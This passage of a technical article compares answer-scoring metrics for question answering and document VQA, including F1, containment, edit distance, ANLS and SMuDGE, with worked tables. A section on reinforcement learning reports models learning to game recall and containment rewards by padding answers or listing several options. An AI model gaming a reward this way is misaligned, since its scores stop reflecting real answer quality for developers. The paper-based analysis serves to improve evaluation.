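F1 and a language-model judge can also rank systems differently. On LoCoMo's questions about time, with GPT-4.1-mini, Mem++ trails Nemori by 41.7 to 57.7 on F1 but leads by 81.4 to 77.6 with the judge. Yehia and colleagues attribute the 16-point F1 gap to phrasing, because the two systems have almost the same F1 with GPT-4o-mini. A judge's score also cannot replace a missing F1 score. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a 27.5-point difference between the two scores on the same LoCoMo answers.

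### Longer answers across 171,228 responses

Answer length can also hide a real effect within a single experiment. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about invented events, so the models could not answer from memory. They gave the models between zero and five documents describing the events. In some runs the extra documents were copies or paraphrases of the first, and in others they were different texts that also supported the answer. The reference answers had a median length of two words.

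Ross's team scored 171,228 answers with exact match, token F1, token recall and a language-model judge. The judge accepted every exact match. It also accepted other answers, which made up 32.0% of the total.

As the number of documents grew, the answers got longer, and exact match and F1 gradually fell in every condition. Exact match fell most for the models whose answers grew most. Token recall held steady or, when the added documents were different texts, rose along with the judge's scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, judged accuracy rose from 72.6% with one document to 87.8% with five different ones. A researcher looking only at exact match would have concluded that the extra documents did harm.

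The agreement between recall and the judge is weaker evidence than it looks. Ross and colleagues instructed the judge to accept answers that include the reference along with other information or name it in a short list, and, in doubtful cases, any answer in which the reference appears. Token recall also scores such answers highly, so the two were bound to agree often. For the same reason, some of the 32.0% may be answers that a stricter marker would reject.

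### Asking for short answers

The simplest fix is to ask the model for a short answer, which clearly raises F1. But some models follow this instruction better than others, so the score partly measures how well they follow it. Ross and colleagues told their models to give the shortest correct answer possible and nothing else, yet the answers still got longer as the number of documents increased. Even with 64 short sample answers to imitate, InstructGPT scored 42 points lower on exact match than when humans judged its answers.

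A prompt that asks for short answers also helps only if every system in the comparison uses it. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, each memory system's official code came with its own answering prompt, so some systems gave wordier answers than others for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Extracting a short answer first

*Memory in the LLM Era* therefore shortened every system's answers with the same procedure before scoring them. The gains on LoCoMo were uneven:

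| Memory system | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 |

Shortening the answers increased Zep's lead over the next system from 0.2 to 4.4 points. MemTree overtook MemoryOS, and LightMem narrowly overtook Mem0. Shortening removes the penalty for wordiness but does not fix F1's other faults. For example, the wrong date "8 May 2023" still scores 0.67.

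Extraction also adds a step that can go wrong, as it did with DROP, a benchmark of counting and arithmetic that Hugging Face removed from its public ranking of open models. Misread numbers were one cause, but the test code also cut the model's output at the first full stop, which it treated as the end of the answer.

One of this rule's two failures was that it cut numbers off at the decimal point, so "12.25" became "12". Hugging Face and its partners looked closely at five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right.

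The second failure came from the way the test prompted the models. The prompt contained several solved examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. A model trained only to continue text will often give its answer, start a new line and then invent the next passage. Generation continued until the first full stop in the invented text, so the scorer received the answer plus part of a made-up passage. One output was the correct answer, "10", followed by a passage heading and a sentence about the 2011 census. Even if the scorer had parsed the number correctly, the seven extra words would have reduced F1 to 2 / (2 + 7), or 0.22. In a discussion on Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user reported the same pattern from Mistral 7B, which answered "10" and then wrote about a basketball team's season.

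Stronger models copied the format of the examples more closely, so they kept writing past the answer more often and scored lower. Hugging Face tested a fix by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break instead and rescoring them. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this could not restore the decimals that the code had already cut off, and a proper fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples.

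GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on the same ranking, had the same kind of fault. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the code for GSM8K cut answers off at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

### Accepting any answer that contains the reference

Another fix is to keep the whole answer and score it 1 if it contains the reference, after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. Some papers call this containment test cover exact match. It accepts "The country is Sweden" for "Sweden" and "Bergen county, New Jersey" for "Bergen", an example from *PEDANTS* that has an F1 of only 0.40.

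Token recall, used without precision, is a graded version of the same idea because it does not penalise extra words. The table compares the four rules on the reference "Sweden", using SQuAD's normalisation.

| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | F1 | Containment | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| The country is Sweden | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden or Norway | no | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
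| Not Sweden | no | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Norway | no | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Containment and recall give full marks to an answer that names two options and to one that denies the reference answer. F1 is little better, since it scores "Not Sweden" higher than the correct sentence. Only exact match rejects all three wrong answers, but it also rejects the correct sentence. Partial edit distance, which compares the reference with the most similar stretch of a longer answer, has the same weakness as containment.

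Containment can also fail on short strings. If the code ignores word boundaries, it finds the reference "10" in "2010" and "no" in "Norway". Requiring whole words removes these errors but not the ones in the table.

Containment still rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. For example, it rejects "May 7, 2023" when the reference is "7 May 2023". Token recall ignores word order, so it gives this answer full marks, but it also gives full marks to the wrong answer "not on 7 May but in June 2023", which contains all three reference words. Longer responses are more likely to contain the reference words by chance.

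### What models learn from these rules

A model that has no reason to list several options may seldom do so, and containment may then be accurate enough. This changes when developers use containment as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever answers score higher.

*MaskSearch* (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching, with token recall as the reward for its answers. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text. The developers then subtracted a penalty for length:

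penalty = 0.2 × log₂(candidate length / (8 × reference length))

An answer up to eight times as long as the reference received no penalty, and each further doubling in length added 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. With a one-word reference, a model could name eight one-word options without penalty. The answers got much shorter, but the model learned to list possible answers within the limit.

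The third reward was a verdict from a language-model judge. It produced a judged score 34.71 points higher than recall did and 19.48 points higher than recall with the penalty. These gains are probably inflated, because the judge that measured them was the same kind of model as the one that gave the reward. *MaskSearch* nevertheless uses token recall for its main benchmark results, the metric its own model had learned to exploit.

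*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, containment and F1 as rewards for a similar model. With containment, the model often wrote long responses that included the right answer along with irrelevant material. With exact match, its responses were shorter and its test results were the worst of the three. F1 gave the best results.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) also switched to an F1 reward, after a reward it calls exact match led to excessively long answers. Under exact match as defined here, any added word would lose the reward, so the earlier reward probably only checked whether the response contained the correct answer.

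The same problem appears when longer answers are scored against a list of required points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a common reward in which a language model checks how many of the desired points a response covers. This is a form of recall, so a response can score well while containing a lot of poor material. The paper proposes measuring precision as well and rewarding the weighted harmonic mean of the two. Token F1 also uses a harmonic mean to combine precision and recall.

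## Computing the edit distance and turning it into a score

Exact match and token F1 both treat a misspelled word as a wrong word. If the reference is "World" and the candidate is "Wolrd", the strings have no token in common, so both metrics give 0, the same score as for "Tuesday". Edit distance compares strings character by character, so a small slip usually lowers the score less than a wrong word does. This helps with typing errors and text that software has misread from an image.

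### Counting the edits

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Cat" is one insertion away from "cats", one deletion away from "ca" and one substitution away from "cut". The distance is the same in both directions, because an insertion in one direction is a deletion in the other.

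Many different sequences of edits lead from one string to another, and trying them all would take far too long. The standard method starts with the beginnings of the two strings and extends them one character at a time. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of the reference and the first j characters of the candidate. Then:

D(i, 0) = i

D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1) if character i of the reference equals character j of the candidate

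D(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1) otherwise

The first two lines cover the cases where one string is empty. Turning i characters into an empty string takes i deletions, and turning an empty string into j characters takes j insertions. In the last line, the values in the minimum correspond to deleting a reference character, inserting a candidate character and replacing the reference character with the candidate character.

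*HeQ* (Cohen, Merhav and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Hebrew reading comprehension benchmark, gives an equivalent definition that starts from the front of the strings. Its line for equal characters should drop the first character of each string, but a misprint leaves both strings unchanged, so a program that copied it would call itself forever.

For "World" and "Wolrd", the method fills the table below. The reference runs down the side and the candidate along the top, and a dash marks the empty string.

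| | – | W | o | l | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the cell at row "r" and column "l", the letters differ and the smallest neighbouring value is the 0 diagonally above and to the left, so the cell gets 1 + 0 = 1. In the next cell to the right, both letters are "r", so the cell copies the 1 diagonally above and to its left.

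The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. Swapping two neighbouring letters is a single typing mistake, but it counts as two edits here. One can replace "r" with "l" and "l" with "r", delete the "r" and insert it again after the "l", or insert an "l" before the "r" and delete the original "l".

The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one edit, so the distance between "World" and "Wolrd" is 1. The R version of RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing strings, offers this distance and a restricted form called optimal string alignment, and RapidFuzz (2026) recommends them where swaps matter. Turning "CA" into "ABC" takes two edits under the full definition, a swap and then an insertion between the swapped letters, but three under the restricted form, which doesn't allow that insertion.

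### Running time

For strings of n and m characters, the table has (n + 1) × (m + 1) cells, and each takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time is proportional to n × m. Since each row depends only on the one above it, a program needs to keep only two rows in memory.

This computation takes negligible time for short answers. RapidFuzz speeds it up further by removing any beginning and end that the strings share, which leaves only "rl" and "lr" in the example, and by processing up to 64 characters at a time.

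The quadratic growth matters for very long texts, and theorists long had reason to think it unavoidable. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, showed that a substantially faster exact algorithm would disprove the strong exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, this is the conjecture that no method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every combination of true and false values for its variables.

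The hypothesis turned out to be false. According to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs in October 2026 that even a weaker version of it fails, and a simpler refutation followed a month later. These proofs removed the argument for the quadratic barrier, but they do not themselves provide a faster way to compute edit distance. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) derives the barrier again from a new, unproved assumption. If true, that assumption would rule out a deterministic algorithm that runs in time n^1.9, but not one that saves only a logarithmic factor.

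Approximate algorithms are faster, but they don't help with scoring. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) discusses subquadratic methods that are accurate to within a factor of three. Such a method could return 6 for the distance between "World" and "Wolrd", which is actually 2. That is more than the number of letters in either word.

### From a count to a score

The raw edit distance is a poor measure of how close an answer is because it ignores length. One wrong letter may turn a four-letter name into a different name but is probably a typo in a forty-letter title, and the distance is 1 in both cases. It also has no upper limit, and the longest answers would dominate an average over many questions.

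Normalised Levenshtein similarity (NLS) therefore divides the distance by the length of the longer string:

NLS = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

The score always lies between 0 and 1 because the distance cannot exceed the length of the longer string. One can always substitute every character of the shorter string and insert the rest of the longer one. With one error, a four-letter name scores 0.75 and a forty-letter title scores 0.975.

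"World" against "Wolrd" scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2025), in *ANLS*, list this pair alongside "Hello World" and "Hello Wolrd", which has the same typo but scores 0.82 because the strings have eleven characters instead of five. Whether the higher score is fairer depends on whether the extra characters carry information. A system that copies a long, predictable phrase around the answer has its errors penalized as lightly as one that finds a long answer.

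### Two formulas called "ratio"

Some libraries normalise differently. They count only insertions and deletions, so a substitution costs 2, and they divide by the combined length of both strings. This distance is called the indel distance, short for insertion and deletion:

indel ratio = 1 − indel distance / (length of one string + length of the other)

The indel distance between "World" and "Wolrd" is also 2, because deleting the "r" and reinserting it after the "l" requires no substitution. The ratio is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, while the NLS is 0.6.

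The indel ratio has the same form as token F1, 2m / (c + r), but it compares characters instead of words and takes their order into account. It equals 2L divided by the combined length of the two strings, where L is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, L is 4 ("Word" or "Wold"), so the ratio is 8/10.

Function names are a poor guide to which formula a program uses. The table lists four functions with the quantity that each computes according to its documentation, and the value that this definition gives for "World" and "Wolrd":

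| Function | What it computes | "World" and "Wolrd" |
|---|---|---|
| `distance` in the Python package Levenshtein | edit distance | 2 |
| `ratio` in the Python package Levenshtein | indel ratio | 0.8 |
| `Levenshtein.normalized_similarity` in RapidFuzz | NLS | 0.6 |
| `fuzz.ratio` in RapidFuzz | indel ratio × 100 | 80 |

The package's documentation, RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*, illustrates both functions with "lewenstein" and "levenshtein", which have a distance of 2 and a ratio of 0.857. `ratio` uses the indel distance, which is 3 for this pair. Putting 2 into its formula instead would give 0.905. NLS would be 0.818.

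Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Koc (2025) uses "Levenshtein ratio" to mean NLS in *Tiny QA Benchmark++*, a small set of questions for quickly checking that a language model still works. One of Koc's rules accepts an answer if the ratio is at least 0.75. If the correct answer is "World", "Wolrd" fails with Koc's formula but passes with the function `ratio`. Readers can't be sure of reproducing a paper's scores unless it prints the formula or names the function.

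The indel ratio is never lower than NLS for the same pair of strings, so the same pass mark is more lenient with the indel ratio. Koc looked for the pass mark that agreed best with exact match and found 0.95. With NLS, an answer with one edit reaches 0.95 only if the longer string has at least 20 characters, so for most names and dates this pass mark gives the same result as exact match, including its false denials.

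### Why a right answer in a sentence scores low

Each insertion or deletion changes the length of a string by one character, and a substitution leaves it unchanged. The edit distance is therefore at least the difference in length between the two strings. Putting that into the formula gives an upper limit:

NLS ≤ length of the shorter string / length of the longer string

The score reaches this limit when deletions alone turn the longer string into the shorter one, as when a sentence contains the reference word for word. SQuAD's normalisation turns "The country is Sweden" into "country is sweden", which has 17 characters. Compared with the 6-character reference "sweden", it has an NLS of 6/17, or 0.35, and an indel ratio of 12/23, or 0.52. Only the indel ratio is above 0.5, the usual cut-off below which ANLS, the average of NLS over all questions, gives no credit.

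A correct answer more than twice as long as the reference always has an NLS below 0.5. For the question about when Caroline went to a support group, the reference "7 May 2023" has 10 characters and the normalised answer "caroline went to lgbtq support group on may 7 2023" has 50, so the NLS can be at most 0.2. The answer scores 0.18 because its day and month are in a different order, while the wrong date "8 May 2023" scores 0.9.

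Token F1 for this sentence is 0.46. Character-level similarity is lower because it counts characters rather than words, and the extra words are longer than the words in the reference.

### Characters or words

The recurrence works on any sequence, so a program can also compare lists of words. Each edit then inserts, deletes or substitutes a whole word, and the program divides the distance by the number of words in the longer list when computing the similarity.

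| Reference | Candidate | NLS, characters | NLS, words | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Wolrd | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hello World | Hello Wolrd | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 May 2023 | 8 May 2023 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 May 2023 | May 7 2023 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| algorithm A is better than B | algorithm B is better than A | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

For one-word answers, word-level NLS is the same as exact match. It gives no credit for near-correct spelling, although giving such credit is the main reason to use edit distance on short answers. On longer text, word-level NLS has an advantage over token F1 because it takes word order into account.

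The last pair in the table comes from *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find errors planted in scientific papers. It compares the passage a model points to with the passage that contains the error, and counts a similarity above 0.5 as a match. Xi and colleagues chose word-level distance partly because it reflects word order, but the two opposite claims about algorithms still score 0.67 and would count as a match. This matters less for locating a passage than it would for marking an answer.

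Their other reason is that character-level measures over-penalise small differences in punctuation and formatting. But word-level comparison often penalises these differences more. If a program splits text only at spaces, a missing comma counts as one wrong word out of perhaps fifty, rather than one wrong character out of perhaps three hundred. Word-level comparison handles punctuation better only if the program removes the punctuation first. It does need less computation: comparing two fifty-word passages takes about 2,600 table cells by word and about 90,000 by character.

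Character-level similarity also gives some credit to unrelated strings, because they share letters by chance. Cohen and colleagues tested this on Hebrew answers. Hebrew attaches prepositions and the article to the noun, so "house" and "in the house" are both single words, and F1 gives no credit when one is scored against the other. The team used answers that annotators had accepted for the same question, which should score high, and 100 wrong answers from a model, which should score low.

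| Pairs | Token F1 | NLS, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers to the same question | 0.576 | 0.389 |
| Wrong answer and reference | 0.019 | 0.233 |

Character-level NLS did worse than F1 on both tests, even in a language where F1 is at an obvious disadvantage. The test on wrong answers favours F1, because the team picked only answers with an F1 below 0.1, but the test on accepted answers has no such bias. Accepted answers often differ in length, as with "king David" and "David", which have an F1 of 0.67 but an NLS of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues responded by using edit distance to compare individual words instead of whole answers.

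### Cleaning the strings first

Edit distance on raw strings treats capital and lower-case letters as different characters, so it counts every difference in case. "SWEDEN" against "Sweden" needs five substitutions and scores 0.17, while lower-casing both strings raises the score to 1. Since version 3.0.0, RapidFuzz no longer lower-cases strings, trims spaces or removes punctuation by default. Upgrading from an earlier version can therefore change a benchmark's scores even if the answers stay the same.

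Edit distance partly offsets the errors that removing punctuation causes. Against "napoleon", the cleaned answer "napoleons" has an NLS of 8/9, or 0.89, where exact match and F1 give 0. But edit distance does not help when cleaning removes a decimal point. "1.5 million" against "15 million" scores 0.91 on the raw strings and 1 after cleaning.

Cleaning can also lower a score, because it shortens the strings, so each remaining difference counts for more. "$5" against "$6" scores 0.5 with the dollar signs and 0 without them.

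Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Two copies of "café" can therefore look identical on screen but have a distance of 2 and an NLS of 0.6. Koc recommends converting both strings to the same Unicode form before computing the distance, which SQuAD's normaliser does not do.

When both strings are empty, the NLS formula divides zero by zero, so this case needs its own rule. RapidFuzz's `fuzz.QRatio` returns 0 for two empty strings, unlike `fuzz.ratio`. A score of 0 would mark every correct abstention on unanswerable questions as wrong.

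### Similar spelling, different answer

Edit distance measures spelling and nothing else. The table gives NLS on the raw strings.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | Distance | NLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hyperthyroidism | hypothyroidism | no | 2 | 0.87 |
| Madrid | Paris | no | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1948 | 1921 | no | 2 | 0.50 |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | yes | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.199999999 | nearly | 9 | 0.18 |

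"Hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism" are opposite conditions, but the words differ by only two edits. "Madrid" and "Paris" share "a", "r" and "i" in the same order, so they score 0.5. The two ranges in centimetres and metres are equal, and 0.199999999 differs from 0.2 only by a typical rounding error, yet both pairs score lower than "Madrid" and "Paris". Peer and colleagues include the 0.2 example to warn that their metric compares numbers as strings.

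Edit distance gives an edit the same weight wherever it occurs. A wrong digit at the start of a price may mean an error of thousands, and one at the end an error of pennies, but the distance is 1 in both cases. RapidFuzz lets users set separate weights for insertions, deletions and substitutions. Those weights apply equally to every character, so they cannot make the "o" in "hypothyroidism" matter more than a doubled letter in a surname.

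## ANLS: partial credit with a cut-off

For questions about images that contain text, the usual score based on edit distance is average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). It averages NLS over all questions, but counts any similarity below a cut-off, usually 0.5, as 0. The cut-off is meant to separate a right answer that the software misread from a wrong answer. The argument for the cut-off is stronger for street signs, where it was first used, than for documents, where researchers now mostly use it.

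### A score for misread signs

*Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito et al., 2019) introduced ANLS together with ST-VQA, a dataset of 31,791 questions about 23,038 photographs. Answering these questions requires reading text in the picture, such as the price on a shop label. Many systems of the time ran OCR on the picture and picked an answer from the strings it returned. They could pick the wrong string, or pick the right one after the OCR software had misread it. If the sign says "Guinness" and the system answers "Guinnoss", ANLS gives 0.88, while exact match gives 0, the same score as for picking the wrong string.

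The metric first scores the candidate against each reference:

s = NLS if NLS is above 0.5

s = 0 otherwise

It then keeps the best score for each question and averages:

ANLS = (1 / N) × sum over the N questions of the best s against any reference

Biten and colleagues chose the 0.5 cut-off by reasoning that a system that gets more than half of the answer wrong has picked the wrong text from the image. They attributed smaller differences to errors in text recognition.

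The cut-off also removes the credit that unrelated strings get for sharing letters by chance. Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) report that a program that returns a random word from the page scores only 0.014 on DocVQA, their dataset of questions about scanned documents.

Partial credit also helped justify collecting fewer references. ST-VQA has one reference for most questions and never more than two, while TextVQA, a similar dataset, has ten answers per question. To check this choice, Biten's team collected ten new answers to each of 1,000 random questions. The majority agreed with the original answer in 84.1% of cases. On the other questions, a system that gives the majority answer can lose points, and edit distance helps only if that answer is spelled similarly to the reference.

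### What the cut-off removes

The documentation for the Python package anls illustrates the rule with a photograph of a Coca-Cola sign. The references are "Coca Cola" and "Coca Cola Company", and the comparison ignores case but not spaces.

| Candidate | Best NLS | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coca cola | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CocaCola | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The Coca | 0.44 | 0 |
| Cola | 0.44 | 0 |

The missing space in "CocaCola" lowers the score by 0.11, the kind of mild penalty that Biten's team wanted. The score falls suddenly at the cut-off, so with nine characters, four errors give 0.56 and five give 0.

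Low similarity doesn't always mean that the system picked the wrong text, because a right answer also falls below the cut-off if it is more than twice as long as the reference, or less than half as long. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, discuss several such answers to questions about documents:

| Reference | Candidate | NLS | ANLS score |
|---|---|---|---|
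| august 1, 1983 | The date of the letter is August 1, 1983. | 0.34 | 0 |
| august 1, 1983 | August 1983 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| decided by a lottery | lottery | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1,700 | about 1,700 | 0.45 | 0 |

The full sentence about the letter scores 0 and the answer that leaves out the day scores 0.79, although human judges thought the two deserved the same score. "Lottery" is a good answer to the question of what decides the terms of committee members. "About 1,700" came from one of the people whose answers set the human score on DocVQA.

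### Scores of exactly 0.5

Implementations differ in how they score a similarity of exactly 0.5. The 2019 formula gives 0, although according to the sentence explaining it, an answer loses credit only when the distance is larger than 0.5. ANLS*, an extension to lists and records by Peer and colleagues, is defined to keep a score of 0.5. Peer and colleagues also say that results computed with ANLS stay the same under ANLS*, but that is true only if the older code also kept 0.5.

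The anls package's documentation is inconsistent about scores equal to the threshold. According to the text, they are kept, but the formula sets them to 0. Scoring "1921" against "1948" with a threshold of 0.5 shows which rule the package applies, because their similarity is exactly 0.5.

Such ties are common among short answers, especially numbers. A two-digit number with one wrong digit scores exactly 0.5, as do most years with the right century but both of the last two digits wrong. Mathew and colleagues found that almost all of the most frequent answers in DocVQA are numbers. If 4% of a system's answers were wrong years of this kind, the choice of rule would change its ANLS by 2 points out of 100. In January 2025 the best model on DocVQA was within 2 points of the human score.

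### A ranking that depends on the metric

ANLS can rank systems differently from exact match. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) reported both metrics for a contest on the ST-VQA data. Two of the contest's three tasks gave systems a list of possible words, while the open-dictionary task required them to read the answer from the picture without one.

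| System, open-dictionary task | ANLS | Exact match | Points from partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTA | 0.282 | 18.13% | 10.1 |
| QAQ | 0.256 | 19.19% | 6.4 |
| Clova AI OCR | 0.215 | 12.53% | 9.0 |
| USTB-TQA | 0.170 | 13.14% | 3.9 |

VTA won on ANLS, but QAQ had more answers exactly right. Clova AI OCR and USTB-TQA also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The last column is the difference between the first two columns on a scale of 0 to 100, and it comes entirely from answers that did not match a reference exactly.

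Answer length explains much of the reversal. QAQ gave one-word answers 98.8% of the time and VTA 76.8% of the time, while 71.2% of the references have one word. QAQ had a slightly higher ANLS on one-word references (0.33 against 0.30), but VTA scored higher on two-word references (0.29 against 0.11).

ANLS also gives partial credit to incomplete answers. USTB-TQA gave only one-word answers in this task, yet it scored 0.07 on two-word references, probably largely from incomplete answers. For example, one reference in the training set is "STARBUCKS COFFEE", and "Starbucks" scores 0.56 against it. "Coffee" scores 0 because it has fewer than half of the reference's characters. Nobody judged the contest answers by hand, so the results can't show whether VTA's extra points went to correct answers that were misread, incomplete answers or wrong ones.

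The contest report also comes closest to testing the cut-off. The organisers counted an answer as correct if its similarity was above a threshold, and plotted the share of correct answers as the threshold rose. They described the curves as quite stable above 0.5 and took this as support for their choice. That description doesn't fit VTA well in the open-dictionary task. Its ANLS of 0.282 means that at least 28.2% of its answers were above the cut-off, but only 18.13% were exact matches, so the share falls by more than a third as the threshold rises from 0.5 to an exact match. Even a flat curve would show only that few answers have intermediate similarities, not that those answers are right.

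### From signs to documents

DocVQA adopted ANLS as its main metric in 2020. It has 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images, mostly from the second half of the twentieth century, including typewritten and handwritten pages. Like Biten's team, Mathew and colleagues chose ANLS because no OCR is perfect. For 13% of the test questions, the reference did not occur anywhere in the output of the commercial OCR software, so a system that copied a continuous stretch of that output could not match it exactly. Some of these failures may come from words in the wrong order, since the output had to be flattened into one line of text.

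InfographicVQA, a dataset of over 30,000 questions on more than 5,000 infographics, uses ANLS too. Tito, Mathew and colleagues (2021) reported winning scores of 0.8705 on single documents and 0.6120 on infographics in *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering*. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, lists ANLS as the primary metric for InfographicVQA.

On DocVQA, people score 0.981 on ANLS and 94.36% on exact match. The 5.64% of human answers that matched no reference therefore account for the remaining 0.037 of the ANLS score, an average of 0.66 each. The best baseline in the 2020 paper, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, scored 0.665 and 55.77%, so its mismatches averaged 0.24. ANLS thus gave much more credit to people's mismatches than to the model's. A useful metric should do this, because people's mismatches are more often harmless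 variations. But an average of 0.24 can still include generous credit for wrong answers.

### Similar spelling, wrong answer

Every candidate in this table is wrong, and every one is above the cut-off:

| Reference | Candidate | ANLS score |
|---|---|---|
| male | female | 0.67 |
| 7 May 2023 | 9 Mar 2021 | 0.70 |
| (910) 741-0673 | (910) 741-5521 | 0.71 |
| thursday 22 october | saturday 24 october | 0.74 |
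| increase | decrease | 0.75 |
| hypertension | hypotension | 0.83 |
| 18-29 year olds | 18-24 year olds | 0.93 |

Only two edits separate "male" from "female", "increase" from "decrease", and "hypertension" from "hypotension". The date in the second row has the wrong day, month and year, but only three of its ten characters need editing. The pairs about the meeting date and the age group are model answers that Nourbakhsh and colleagues quote.

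A system that answers "decrease" for "increase" has more likely misunderstood the question or picked the wrong word from the page than misread the text. The cut-off should catch such mistakes. OCR software confuses characters that look alike, so it may turn "12" into "1z", but it is very unlikely to read "male" as "female" or to change one prefix into another with the opposite meaning.

The cut-off works only if two different strings in the same image usually differ in more than half of their characters. That is a reasonable assumption for photographs. Mathew and colleagues found that images in the datasets of everyday photographs average no more than 13 words. A DocVQA page averages 183, and its tables and forms often contain many dates, prices or telephone numbers in the same format. A system that reads the wrong row can easily return a string close to the right one.

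Even a real reading error may deserve no credit. In an example from Nourbakhsh's team, the reference is "up to 12 milligrams". The candidate "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95 although the dose is unreadable, while the correct "up to 12 mgs" scores 0.63.

Moving the cut-off would not solve the problem. The wrong answer "18-24 year olds" scores higher than the right answer "CocaCola", which is missing a space, so any cut-off strict enough to reject the first also rejects the second.

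### Checking the type and the place of an answer

Nourbakhsh and colleagues criticise ANLS for ignoring what type of answer the question needs and whether the answer appears in the document. One of their questions asks how many milligrams of iron are in enriched farina, and the correct answer is 12. A model that answers 8.5 has taken a number from the right column but the wrong row, while a model that answers 26 has given a number that isn't on the page. They report an NLS of 0.5 for "26", but turning "12" into "26" takes two edits, so the score should be 0, the same as for "8.5". Their criticism still holds, because ANLS doesn't distinguish an invented answer from one taken from the wrong place in the document.

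Their replacement, called SMuDGE, combines two scores:

SMuDGE = α × match + (1 − α) × location

The match score depends on the type of the reference:

- For text, it is NLS.
- For a number, it is 1 if the candidate has the same value and 0 otherwise. The rule forgives differences of scale, such as thousands against millions.
- For a mixture of the two, it combines a number score and a text score in a weighted harmonic mean that gives the number ten times the weight. Three annotators, comparing four possible weights on 100 answers from DocVQA, picked ten most often.

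The location score measures how far the candidate is from the reference on the page:

location = e^(−d / (1 − d))

Here d is the distance between the two as a fraction of the page size. If the candidate does not appear on the page, d is 1 and the score is 0.

Nourbakhsh's team set α to 0.25, so three quarters of the total score depends on where the answer is. They chose this value using DUDE, another document benchmark, because it best rewarded models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy. This is an indirect reason to prefer a weight, and it doesn't show that people would grade answers this way.

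They then re-ranked the top ten entries on the September 2024 DocVQA leaderboard. Human performance and the model Qwen2-VL kept their places, and all the others moved, most of them only slightly. Rankings changed least on questions with textual answers, where SMuDGE is closest to ANLS, and more on those with numerical answers.

The team tested which metric people agree with by collecting pairs of answers that ANLS and SMuDGE ranked in opposite orders. Three researchers chose which answer in each pair should score higher. At least two of them agreed on 180 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and they sided with SMuDGE in most cases on all three benchmarks. ANLS matched their judgments most often on InfographicVQA, where misspelled numbers were most common. In one of those pairs, the reference was "2.72" and a model answered "2. 72", which ANLS scored 0.8 and SMuDGE scored 0. Because the sample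 contains only pairs on which the metrics disagreed, it can't be used to estimate how often ANLS is wrong overall.

SMuDGE also gives false credit because it weights location so heavily. For example, "up to 1z milligrams" still gets 0.75. The formula also gives too much credit to wrong answers from neighbouring cells. The paper puts 8.5 at a distance of 0.2 from the correct 12, which gives a location score of 0.78 and a total of 0.58. Its table prints 0.02 and 0.01 instead, so the formula or the example must contain an error. The method also needs the position of every word on the page, and it covers only answers that a system can copy as a single stretch of text. The rule for numbers has neither limitation, and a benchmark could adopt it alone.

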